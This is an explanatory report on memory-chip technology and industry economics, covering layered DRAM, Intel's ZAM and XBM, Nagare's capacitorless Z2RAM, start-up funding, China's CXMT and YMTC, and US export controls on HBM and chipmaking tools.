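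No flat layout for a single-bit cell can be smaller than 4F². Once they reach that limit, makers have to shrink F or build cells in layers, as they did with flash. Layering is harder for DRAM because every cell needs a capacitor, which has to lie on its side. If the capacitor kept its length of 1,000 nanometres and needed a strip 40 nanometres wide, it would cover 40,000 square nanometres, compared with 1,350 for a 6F² cell when F is 15 nanometres. The maker would need 30 layers to match the density of a flat chip, even without counting the space for transistors. A shorter capacitor would lower that number but weaken the signal.

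The American company NEO Semiconductor announced a proof of concept for a layered DRAM in April 2026. The DRAM uses the manufacturing steps of 3D flash, and NEO hopes to license the design to large memory makers. Wccftech's *3D X-DRAM Hits Proof-of-Concept* describes versions with and without a capacitor, and a simulated retention time (how long a cell keeps its data) of up to 450 seconds.

Another way to improve the capacitor is to change its insulator. In April 2025 AleksandarK reported in *"DRAM+" Non-Volatile Memory Combines DRAM Speed With Flash Persistence* that Ferroelectric Memory Co. and its partner Neumonda would try to sell a DRAM-like memory whose capacitor uses ferroelectric hafnium oxide, which holds its state without power. The partners are aiming at specialized uses and leaving the mass market to the large manufacturers.

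### Does the boom pay for the new cells or delay them?

The AI boom can speed up the move to upright transistors even though DRAM makers chose that direction before the shortage. Research budgets have grown, at Micron by 83% in a year, and upright transistors need wafer-bonding machines that other new products also use. But Samsung showed its plans for upright transistors at a conference in 2024, and shrinking today's cells would have run into the same limits without AI.

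The case for a delay rests on factory space. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. At 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, the density SK hynix reached in DDR4, it holds about 20,900 gigabits, which at the third-quarter average price of $1.90 would sell for

20,900 × $1.90 ≈ $40,000

before allowing for faulty chips. A year earlier the same wafer would have brought in about $9,000. So a maker that gives up 1,000 wafers of production to test a new cell now loses $40 million of sales, compared with $9 million before. A company's accounts record only what the trial wafers cost to process, so this loss never appears as research spending, but managers who decide how to use a full factory will be aware of it. HBM makers faced a similar choice over hybrid bonding and stayed with solder.

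It is harder to tell whether the new cells are late. In September 2024, Patel and colleagues treated 4F² as one of the industry's short-term steps. TechInsights' *Q2 2026 Memory Technology Review* (2026) still described scaling limits as pushing makers towards it. Nineteen months is too short to reveal a delay in a technology that takes many years to develop. The success of Samsung's 1c process would also explain some postponement, even if profits had been ordinary.

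The boom probably funds more development, but it also makes it expensive to stop a running line and convert it. Makers can avoid that by installing a new process in the empty cleanroom of a new building. The main new buildings open in 2028. If prices fall then, makers will still want a lower cost per bit, which is why flash makers kept adding layers through the losses of 2019 and 2023. A cell that works in phones, laptops and servers would also have many buyers outside AI.

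### Intel's return to memory

Intel began as a memory company. It sold its first SRAM chip in 1969 and its first DRAM chip in 1970. According to TrendForce's *Intel and Memory* (2026), Japanese makers were getting up to 40% higher yields by the early 1980s, and Intel left DRAM in 1985, when DRAM made up less than 5% of its business. In the late 1990s Intel backed Rambus's RDRAM, a faster but more expensive kind of DRAM, and gave it up in 2001. In 2020 it agreed to sell its flash business to SK hynix for $9 billion, and in 2022 it wound down its Optane memory business.

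Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in August 2026 that he used to advise people not to invest in memory because it was "a kind of commodity business." He now calls a new memory architecture one of his pet projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO hints at return to the memory business*, and has hired Seok-Hee Lee, a former head of SK hynix. All About Industries notes that he gave no specific plan to return to ordinary DRAM or flash.

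Intel's most advanced project is Z-Angle Memory (ZAM), which it announced on 2 February 2026 with Saimemory, a company that the Japanese technology group SoftBank founded in 2024. Intel does the early development and helps validate standards, while Saimemory is responsible for turning the design into a product. TechRadar reports that SoftBank is putting about 3 billion yen ($19 million) into the prototype phase and that Intel is contributing technology instead of money.

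ZAM stacks nine layers of largely conventional DRAM, joined by fusion bonding, which presses their smooth surfaces directly together without solder. The silicon between one layer and the next is 3 micrometres thick, so the silicon in all nine adds up to about 27 micrometres. A single chip in a 16-layer HBM4 stack takes up about 46 micrometres of height, including its share of the gaps. Thinner layers shorten the vertical wires. The design also routes connections diagonally to reduce heat problems, according to Wccftech's report on a prototype that Intel showed in Japan in 2026.

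Intel is aiming for ZAM to have about twice HBM4's bandwidth in the same area, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware reported an early promise of two to three times the capacity of HBM, but TechRadar gives the nine-layer design at most 9 GB, less than a fifth of the 48 GB in an HBM4 stack. The capacity promise presumably refers to a later version or to several stacks together. Saimemory has published no data rates, but TechRadar derives a bandwidth of about 2.5 TB a second from the company's earlier promise of up to three times the speed of HBM3. Samsung's HBM4 stacks already deliver about 3 TB a second, so ZAM would need its advantage in area or power to stand out by 2030.

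Intel has also patented cross-batch memory (XBM). An XBM chip would hold between 0.5 and 5 GB, roughly the range of an HBM4 chip, and the whole unit would take up the same space as an HBM4 stack. Unlike HBM4, XBM would send its data over UCIe, the open standard that high-bandwidth flash also uses, so it would not need a silicon interposer. Each cell would have the usual transistor and capacitor, but the cells would sit in the wiring layers above the silicon, leaving more room below them for through-silicon vias. Transistors in those layers can't be made of ordinary crystalline silicon, so the cells would need a new manufacturing process. *Intel challenges HBM leaders with XBM and ZAM* (Liang, 2026) predicts compatibility problems and gives a target of about 2030.

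### Stacks turned on their side

Research groups in Korea and Japan propose turning the HBM stack on its side, so that the chips stand upright like books on a shelf. The Korean design is called V-Die and the Japanese one is called MOSAIC (Uko, 2026, *Researchers turn HBM on its side to tackle AI memory's heat wall*).

In a normal stack, heat from the bottom chip has to pass through every chip above it and the layers of oxide and filler between them. Upright chips would each have a direct path to the cooling plate, and each could have its own connections at the bottom instead of sending data through its neighbours. That should allow more chips and more bandwidth.

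The geometry creates new problems. A normal DRAM chip is several millimetres wide, while an HBM4 stack can be at most 775 micrometres tall. Makers would have to cut the chips into narrow strips or change the package around them. They would also need a way to connect wires to a chip's edge. Uko describes neither design as proven.

### Nagare's cell without a capacitor

Nagare Labs, a start-up founded by Suman Datta and Shimeng Yu of the Georgia Institute of Technology, wants to remove the capacitor. Its Z2RAM cell has two transistors. The first puts charge on the gate of the second, and the amount of charge determines how easily current flows through the second. The chip reads the cell by measuring that current, which leaves the charge in place, so it doesn't have to write the data back after every read.

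Intel's early DRAM chips already used this principle, with three transistors per cell and the bit stored on the gate of the middle one. Makers abandoned this "gain cell" in the 1970s because a cell with one transistor and one capacitor took less space. Newer versions use transistors made of oxide semiconductors such as IGZO (indium gallium zinc oxide), which leak extremely little current when switched off. A factory can also deposit them in the wiring layers above a finished chip.

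A gate holds very little charge, so the design depends on low leakage. Suppose the gate has a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads and can lose 0.1 volts before the bit becomes unreadable. It can then lose only 10⁻¹⁷ coulombs, or about 60 electrons. The Belgian research centre imec, which demonstrated a two-transistor cell in 2020, estimated a leakage of 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ amperes per micrometre of transistor width, according to imec's *A novel DRAM memory cell with two IGZO-based transistors*. For a transistor 0.1 micrometres wide, that gives

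10⁻¹⁷ ÷ (3 × 10⁻²⁰) ≈ 330 seconds

A silicon transistor leaking 10⁻¹⁵ amperes would lose the bit in a hundredth of a second.

Nagare's strongest measured result is close to this estimate. Downing (2026), in *Gelsinger-backed Nagare Labs' capacitorless Z2RAM promises SRAM speed with DRAM density*, reports that the founders raised retention at 85°C from 0.1 seconds to over 300 across their papers. Ordinary DRAM is refreshed every 32 milliseconds. But the published tests stop at 85°C, and Nagare plans to bond its memory on top of a processor, which can run hotter. Posch (2026), in *Z2RAM*, reports that the cell still has stability problems.

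The figures for density and speed are projections. *Esta nueva memoria promete resolver uno de los mayores problemas* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Nagare is aiming for more than five times the density of SRAM at similar bandwidth, so the area that holds 64 MB of SRAM would hold 320 MB of Z2RAM. DRAM is about twenty times as dense as SRAM, so Z2RAM would still be only a quarter as dense as DRAM, but it would be very useful on a processor. With five times as much memory, Groq's first chip would have held about 1.15 GB, and the 40 GB model would have needed 35 chips instead of 174.

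Similar cells show that keeping SRAM's speed may be hard. *Let2Gain* (2026), a study of processors for language models, compares 1 MB blocks of three kinds of memory.

| Cell | Area per bit | Bandwidth | Leakage power | Keeps data for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 0.80 µm² | 256 GB/s | 264 mW | as long as the power is on |
| Two silicon transistors | 0.62 µm² | 128 GB/s | 29 mW | 20 microseconds |
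| Oxide and silicon transistors | 0.40 µm² | 64 GB/s | 26 mW | 200 microseconds |

The oxide cell is half the size of an SRAM cell and wastes a tenth as much power, but it has a quarter of the bandwidth. Its retention is also more than a million times shorter than Nagare's, which suggests designers can choose very different balances between speed and leakage. *Let2Gain* works around the short retention by using these cells for data the processor needs only briefly. If the silicon version had to keep its data, rewriting 1 MB at 128 GB a second would take about 8 of every 20 microseconds.

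Nagare would need about three layers of these oxide cells to reach its density target. That seems feasible, since *CMOS+X* (2025), a simulation study of similar memory on graphics processors, cites experiments with up to ten layers of oxide transistors. The study also reports that TSMC and Samsung are working on these materials, so Nagare may have to compete with the companies best able to manufacture its cell.

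### How much money the newcomers have

Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel until 2024, backs Nagare through the investment firm Playground Global. 东方财富网's *前英特尔 CEO 基辛格押注新 AI 内存* (2026) reports that Playground led Nagare's first funding round, of $5 million. RIKEN, Japan's national research institute, took a stake in Saimemory on 27 March 2026 and will build a system for evaluating ZAM's performance (RIKEN, 2026). NEDO, a state development agency, also chose the project for a subsidy.

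| Company | Product | Funding | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majestic Labs | servers with very large memories | $100 million | announced November 2025 |
| RAAAM | gain cells to replace SRAM | $17.5 million | reported November 2025 |
| Saimemory | stacked DRAM (ZAM) | about $19 million from SoftBank, plus public money | 2026 |
| Nagare Labs | capacitorless cell | $5 million | reported October 2026 |

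Majestic Labs raised the largest sum, $100 million, but is not developing a new cell. SiliconANGLE's *Majestic Labs launches with $100M to build memory-dense AI servers* (2025) reports that three chip executives run the company, one of whom had led Google's work on chips for consumer devices. RAAAM, a company from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, also sells its design for small devices, and the chipmaker NXP led its funding round, according to James's *Memory Startup Pitches Space-Efficient 'GCRAM' as SRAM Drop-In* (2025). RAAAM therefore depends less on AI data centres than the other companies do.

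Micron spent $1.91 billion on research in its latest quarter, or about $21 million a day. It spends more than SoftBank's contribution to the ZAM prototype in a day, and the equivalent of Nagare's funding in about six hours. Start-ups can do a lot with small sums while they are testing single cells in a university laboratory, but making complete, working chips costs far more. Japan's government put 30 billion yen into Elpida, ten times SoftBank's contribution to ZAM, and that investment failed.

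### What a newcomer has to get through

Besides needing money, a company with a new memory has to pass each customer's qualification tests, and even experienced makers can have trouble with these, as SK hynix did with HBM4. Designing a processor around a memory with a single supplier is also a large risk, so customers will want a standard that other makers can follow. XBM would start with an advantage because UCIe already exists, while Nagare still has to settle how its memory would connect to other companies' processors.

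Finding a factory may be the hardest part during a shortage. Nagare is looking for a manufacturing partner because a university cleanroom can't produce enough. It says its process needs no extreme ultraviolet machines, which would let older factories make the chip. NEO needs a large maker to license its design, but those companies can already sell every ordinary wafer they produce. Intel has its own factories but has not made DRAM in four decades.

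ZAM's likely manufacturer is PSMC, which grew out of Powerchip, the company that expanded so heavily in 2006. Wang (2026) reports in *Taiwan joins post-HBM memory race with Intel, SoftBank* that PSMC took part in the nine-layer demonstration with the Taiwanese memory designer AP Memory. But PSMC's sales of its own DRAM have soared in the shortage, so its factory space is expensive to lend. SoftBank's $19 million equals the sales value of fewer than 500 wafers at a leading maker's prices.

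The newcomers' timetables also look unfavourable.

| Design | State in 2026 | Expected on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Angle Memory | prototype shown | 2029 or 2030 |
| XBM | patent | around 2030 or later |
| V-Die and MOSAIC | research designs | no date |
| Z2RAM | laboratory cells | samples by about 2030, sales by about 2036 |

TechInsights' *Intel, Softbank Announce Z-Angle Memory to Compete with HBM* (2026) gives 2028 for a ZAM prototype and 2030 for sales, while TechRadar reports a launch in 2029. Even a 2029 launch would come a year or more after the main new DRAM factories are due to open. New products usually need several years of high prices to build up volume, and 3D XPoint had hardly reached the market when DRAM prices fell by more than half.

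A fall in prices would hurt XBM more than ZAM. ZAM uses largely conventional cells, so its makers would have to recover only the cost of the bonding and the special layout, as HBM's makers did in the lean years. XBM's makers would also have to recover the cost of a new way to make the cell, while competing with cheap HBM. Intel has left the memory business before when prices or sales disappointed, which gives customers a reason to wait.

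Nagare competes mainly with SRAM, whose price has little to do with the DRAM cycle. Every processor needs SRAM, so a denser replacement could also sell for phones and ordinary servers. Nagare's date is 2036, so the current shortage will affect it mostly through its investors, who would have to keep funding it for about ten years, probably including at least one slump.

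## China's memory makers and export controls

Nagare and the other start-ups need investors who will keep paying through a slump. China's two large memory makers had such investors from the start. CXMT, which makes DRAM, lost money every year until 2025 but kept building factories. The shortage has since made it very profitable. YMTC makes flash and plans to make DRAM too. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced memory technology from China.

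### How CXMT paid for its first ten years

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) was founded in 2016, according to China Daily's *China greenlights IPO registration of major memory chipmaker CXMT* (2026). Its home city, Hefei, has invested over 220 billion yuan (about $33 billion) of state capital in new industries, according to Cao's *How China's 'Hefei model' spawned a chipmaker's multibillion-dollar IPO plan*. According to Baptista's *What is CXMT and how did it become China's DRAM champion?*, state-owned shareholders, including local government investors and the national chip fund known as the Big Fund, held 36.29% of CXMT before its share listing in July 2026. CXMT's chairman, Zhu Yiming, previously founded the memory designer GigaDevice.

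CXMT drew on the patents and technical documents of the bankrupt Qimonda. CXMT (2025) credits its own research for its technology in the draft prospectus for its listing. Whatever the technology's source, owning a design did not make the company profitable. The table, in billions of yuan, combines figures from the draft prospectus with later ones from Yicai's *Chipmaker CXMT Is Cleared for Chinese Mainland's Biggest IPO in Four Years* and 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：2026年前三季度净利润1320.4亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026).

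| Period | Revenue | Profit or loss for shareholders | Factories and equipment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 8 | −8.3 | 68.0 |
| 2023 | about 9 | −16.3 | 84.5 |
| 2024 | about 24 | −7.1 | 153.1 |
| 2025 | 61.8 | +1.9 | 171.6 (in June) |
| January to September 2026 | 269.0 | +132.0 | – |

The average price of CXMT's main products fell by 44% in 2023, but its revenue rose slightly, so it must have sold roughly twice as much memory as the year before. Depreciation alone came to 10.6 billion yuan, more than its revenue. Micron cut its factory spending by 36% in its 2023 financial year, while the value of CXMT's factories and equipment grew by 24% in 2023 and 81% in 2024.

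CXMT's equity, meaning its assets minus its debts, rose from $8.9 billion at the end of 2022 to $16.9 billion in June 2025, although the company lost more than $4 billion in between. Investors must therefore have put in about $12 billion, on top of what CXMT borrowed. Few private investors would have done that for a company that was selling below cost.

By 2025 CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with about 7.7% of the market. Low-power memory, mainly for phones, brought in 66% of its revenue, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). DRAM technology was changing quickly, which is difficult for a late entrant. Liao's *CXMT IPO* cites prospectus figures showing that DDR5's share of the market for standard DDR memory rose from 32% to 71% between 2023 and 2025. CXMT was also making DDR5 by the time of its draft prospectus, but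 it acknowledged that its manufacturing technology still lagged behind that of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

### YMTC and bonded flash

YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), in Wuhan, is also state-backed but has not listed its shares. Its two existing plants can process 200,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs*.

YMTC's best-known contribution is a method of bonding a wafer of flash cells to a wafer of control circuits. Making the wafers separately lets the factory choose the best process for each and keeps the control transistors from being exposed to the heat needed to build the cells. This hybrid bonding is much easier for flash than for HBM, because flash needs it only once per chip and can use whole wafers, while HBM chips are joined one by one. Samsung has reportedly licensed YMTC's patents on the method,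 which would be one of the few cases of a leading memory maker paying a Chinese rival for technology.

### Tools first, from October 2022

The American controls began with chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, set the thresholds in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to supply any plant in China that makes DRAM with a half-pitch (the F in a 6F² cell) of 18 nanometres or less, or flash with 128 layers or more. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned plants and decide case by case on plants owned by multinationals. This distinction mattered a great deal to Samsung and SK Hynix, which both have large memory plants in China. Americans also needed a licence to help advanced plants in China develop or produce chips.

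A DRAM maker that cannot get past the 18-nanometre threshold would need about 1.44 times as much cell area to store the same data as one that reaches 15 nanometres. A 6F² cell covers 1,944 square nanometres when F is 18 nanometres, and 1,350 when F is 15. The rule does not prevent CXMT from trying to print finer lines with the machines it already has, but doing so usually takes more steps and ruins more chips.

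The bureau extended its export controls to more types of chipmaking tools in October 2023. Its stated aim throughout was to slow China's military modernisation, including the use of AI in weapons and surveillance.

### Why HBM came next

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of HBM itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that HBM provides the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models and supercomputers need. Decode speed depends on memory bandwidth, so a country that cannot buy HBM ends up with slow AI processors even if it can design good ones. The restriction was also easy to enforce because three companies made nearly all HBM.

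Two of those companies are Korean, which would normally put most of the world's HBM beyond the reach of American law. The bureau therefore used a foreign direct product rule. Under such a rule, the United States claims control over items made abroad with certain American technology, software or tools, and requires a licence to send them to the places or buyers the rule covers. Memory factories everywhere depend on American equipment, so the rule can reach HBM made in Korea.

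The US export control on HBM is based on a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), it applies above 2 GB a second per square millimetre. For a stack covering 100 square millimetres, the threshold is 200 GB a second. An HBM2 stack of that size exceeds this at its full 307 GB a second, and an HBM3E stack reaches about six times the threshold. A DDR5 module delivers 51 GB a second from a circuit board of about 4,000 square millimetres, or roughly 0.01 GB a second per square millimetre. The control therefore covers nearly all HBM sold today but not ordinary memory.

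The December package also covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). American exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the list. YMTC had been on it since December 2022. Baptista reported in July 2026 that an American government committee had approved adding CXMT but that nobody had carried out the decision. The Pentagon had meanwhile designated CXMT a Chinese military company. In April a cross-party group of American politicians proposed tighter limits on sales of chipmaking tools to China, Reuters reported.

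### What the shortage did for CXMT

In the third quarter of 2026, CXMT's revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), more than seven times as much as a year earlier. Its profit was 54.4 billion yuan, more than the 40.9 billion yuan in losses it had accumulated by June 2025. Its gross margin was 89.5%, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). Micron, which has better technology, had a margin of 87%. The difference is probably because CXMT sold almost no HBM, which had become less profitable than ordinary DRAM.

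Over the same year, worldwide DRAM revenue rose to 4.7 times its earlier level and CXMT's rose to 7.1 times. Most of CXMT's increase therefore came from higher prices, which benefited every maker, and a further factor of about 1.5 came from taking business from competitors. Counterpoint put CXMT's market share at 9%, up from 5% a year earlier. The three leaders had moved capacity towards HBM and servers, and Chinese phone makers turned to CXMT for the memory they could no longer get. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reported that CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, told an investor briefing that fuller factories and better yields had also contributed to the growth, and that the company had signed long-term supply agreements with several large customers.

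CXMT raised about 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) from its share listing, nearly twice the 29.5 billion it had planned. In September it announced 35 billion yuan of spending on wafer testing and new products, much of it from the extra money raised, according to Yicai's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities* (2026). The original plan for the listing had set aside 9 billion yuan for research into future kinds of DRAM. CXMT is returning very little to shareholders for now, with a share buyback of 1 to 2 billion yuan announced on the day it reported its third-quarter profit.

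Most of the expansion is still to come. *CXMT plans second chip plant in Beijing*, an August 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes new CXMT plants in Shanghai and Hefei and discussions about another elsewhere. Together they could double CXMT's capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month, and it was also discussing a second plant in Beijing. Volume production in Shanghai is due in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. YMTC is finishing a third plant and plans two more, each with room for 100,000 wafers a month. About half of the third plant's output should be DRAM, which would give China a second large DRAM maker.

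CXMT wants 30% of the DRAM market by 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*). That looks very ambitious. CXMT now has 9%, and if its rivals' output stayed flat, doubling its own would raise its share to about 17% (18 ÷ 109). Reaching 30% would take more than four times its present output, even with no growth from rivals. Those rivals are also building, and Shilov expects limited access to advanced tools to restrict CXMT's growth.

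### Chinese HBM

CXMT is much weaker in HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of December 2026, although only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable. At SK Hynix, about 70% are usable. If both companies spent the same on each chip they started, a usable chip from CXMT would cost about 2.8 times as much (70 ÷ 25, the midpoint of CXMT's range).

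The gap in skill may be smaller than it looks. If those figures refer to finished stacks of eight chips, and every loss happens while joining the layers, CXMT joins each layer successfully about 84% of the time and SK Hynix about 96%. Raising CXMT's rate to 90% would lift its share of good stacks from 25% to 43%. Low yields in new memory usually improve quickly once a factory is running, so a starting yield of 25% is weak evidence of what the yield will be in 2028.

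CXMT also lags in performance. One of Reuters' sources said its HBM3E behaved more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Eight stacks running at the HBM3 standard's top speed would deliver 6,552 GB a second. That would limit a single user of the 40 GB model described earlier to about 160 tokens a second, compared with about 410 with eight standard HBM4 stacks.

### Have the controls slowed China's AI hardware?

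Export controls have clearly made HBM harder to get and more expensive in China. Popa reports that Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output, and that HBM bought through unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose. Some of that increase would have happened without the controls, because ordinary memory became far more expensive everywhere. But the average price of HBM was lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so buyers outside China were not paying several times more for it.

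How long the delay lasts depends mainly on CXMT. *The Information* reported in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, which could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI processors. That would put CXMT about three years behind SK Hynix, and Samsung is already selling HBM4.

The controls on chipmaking tools have had a less obvious effect. CXMT kept increasing its output quickly after 2022 and was making DDR5 by 2025. The controls have probably kept its cost per bit higher, but memory prices are now so high that a wafer made by an older process still earns a great deal. The higher cost will matter more when prices fall.

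### Have they paid for a rival industry?

Zhang's article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that tighter American controls are speeding up China's push for self-sufficiency. A state newspaper has an obvious reason to present the controls as self-defeating, but the argument is worth testing because the same logic appeals to many critics of export controls. If Chinese customers cannot buy foreign products, they have to buy Chinese ones, and their money pays for the learning a new maker needs.

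This does not fit the facts well for ordinary DRAM, which is nearly all of CXMT's business. The HBM control still allows foreign DDR5 and phone memory to be sold in China. CXMT's profits came from a worldwide shortage, and it won phone customers because the Korean and American makers preferred to sell to data centres. China's own ban on some purchases of Micron's products in 2023 did more to protect its market. CXMT and YMTC were also founded years before the first of these controls, and CXMT's investors were already accepting large losses.

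The argument is much stronger for HBM. A product that yields 25%, performs like the previous generation and will probably cost more than foreign equivalents would have no customers in an open market. CXMT has sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers because they have no better supplier. Their orders will pay for its early mistakes, the expensive part of entering the business, whereas Intel had to pay for that stage of 3D XPoint itself.

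Chinese toolmakers may gain the most from this protection. More than half of the equipment in YMTC's third plant comes from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. Before the controls, a Chinese memory maker had little reason to risk its yields on an unproven local machine. Flash is a good place for toolmakers to start, since adding layers depends more on etching and coating than on the finest lithography. In its 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's funding of its own toolmakers, in response to the earlier restrictions, as a reason to tighten them.

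The export controls have delayed Chinese AI processors and have also given Chinese HBM and tool companies customers they could not otherwise have won. Most of the money came from the AI boom. CXMT used to depend on its investors, but a shortage that began in 2025, which the American government had no control over, now lets it pay for much of its own expansion.

### Who would stop building in a slump?

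State money changes how a glut ends by affecting whether new factories get built. Any maker keeps an existing factory running while the price covers its cash costs. But a private maker has no reason to build a new one if it expects the price to stay below the full cost of a chip, and lenders would refuse to finance it. A government that wants a domestic supply of memory may fund the factory anyway, as CXMT's accounts for 2023 and 2024 suggest.

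In 2023 this hardly affected world prices because CXMT was small. It now has about 9% of the market, and if its share of output is similar, doubling its capacity would add about 9% to the world's DRAM supply. If buyers are as insensitive to price as they appear in the 2026 figures, that would lower the price by about a third, before counting any new factory in Korea, Japan or the United States. Buyers become more flexible over several years, so the real fall should be smaller, but CXMT alone could now lower world prices noticeably.

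There are reasons to expect more restraint than in 2023. CXMT now has public shareholders and large profits to protect, and its long-term agreements reduce the need to dump chips. Its price could also fall by almost 90% from the third-quarter level before it sold below its present cost, though depreciation on the new plants will raise that cost. State support does not guarantee survival either, since Japan's Elpida went bankrupt despite receiving it.

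Still, the other makers cannot count on it. To hold world output steady while CXMT doubled its own, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have to cut theirs by about a tenth, and CXMT would get much of the benefit. That makes production cuts, which ended the last two slumps, less attractive to the three companies.
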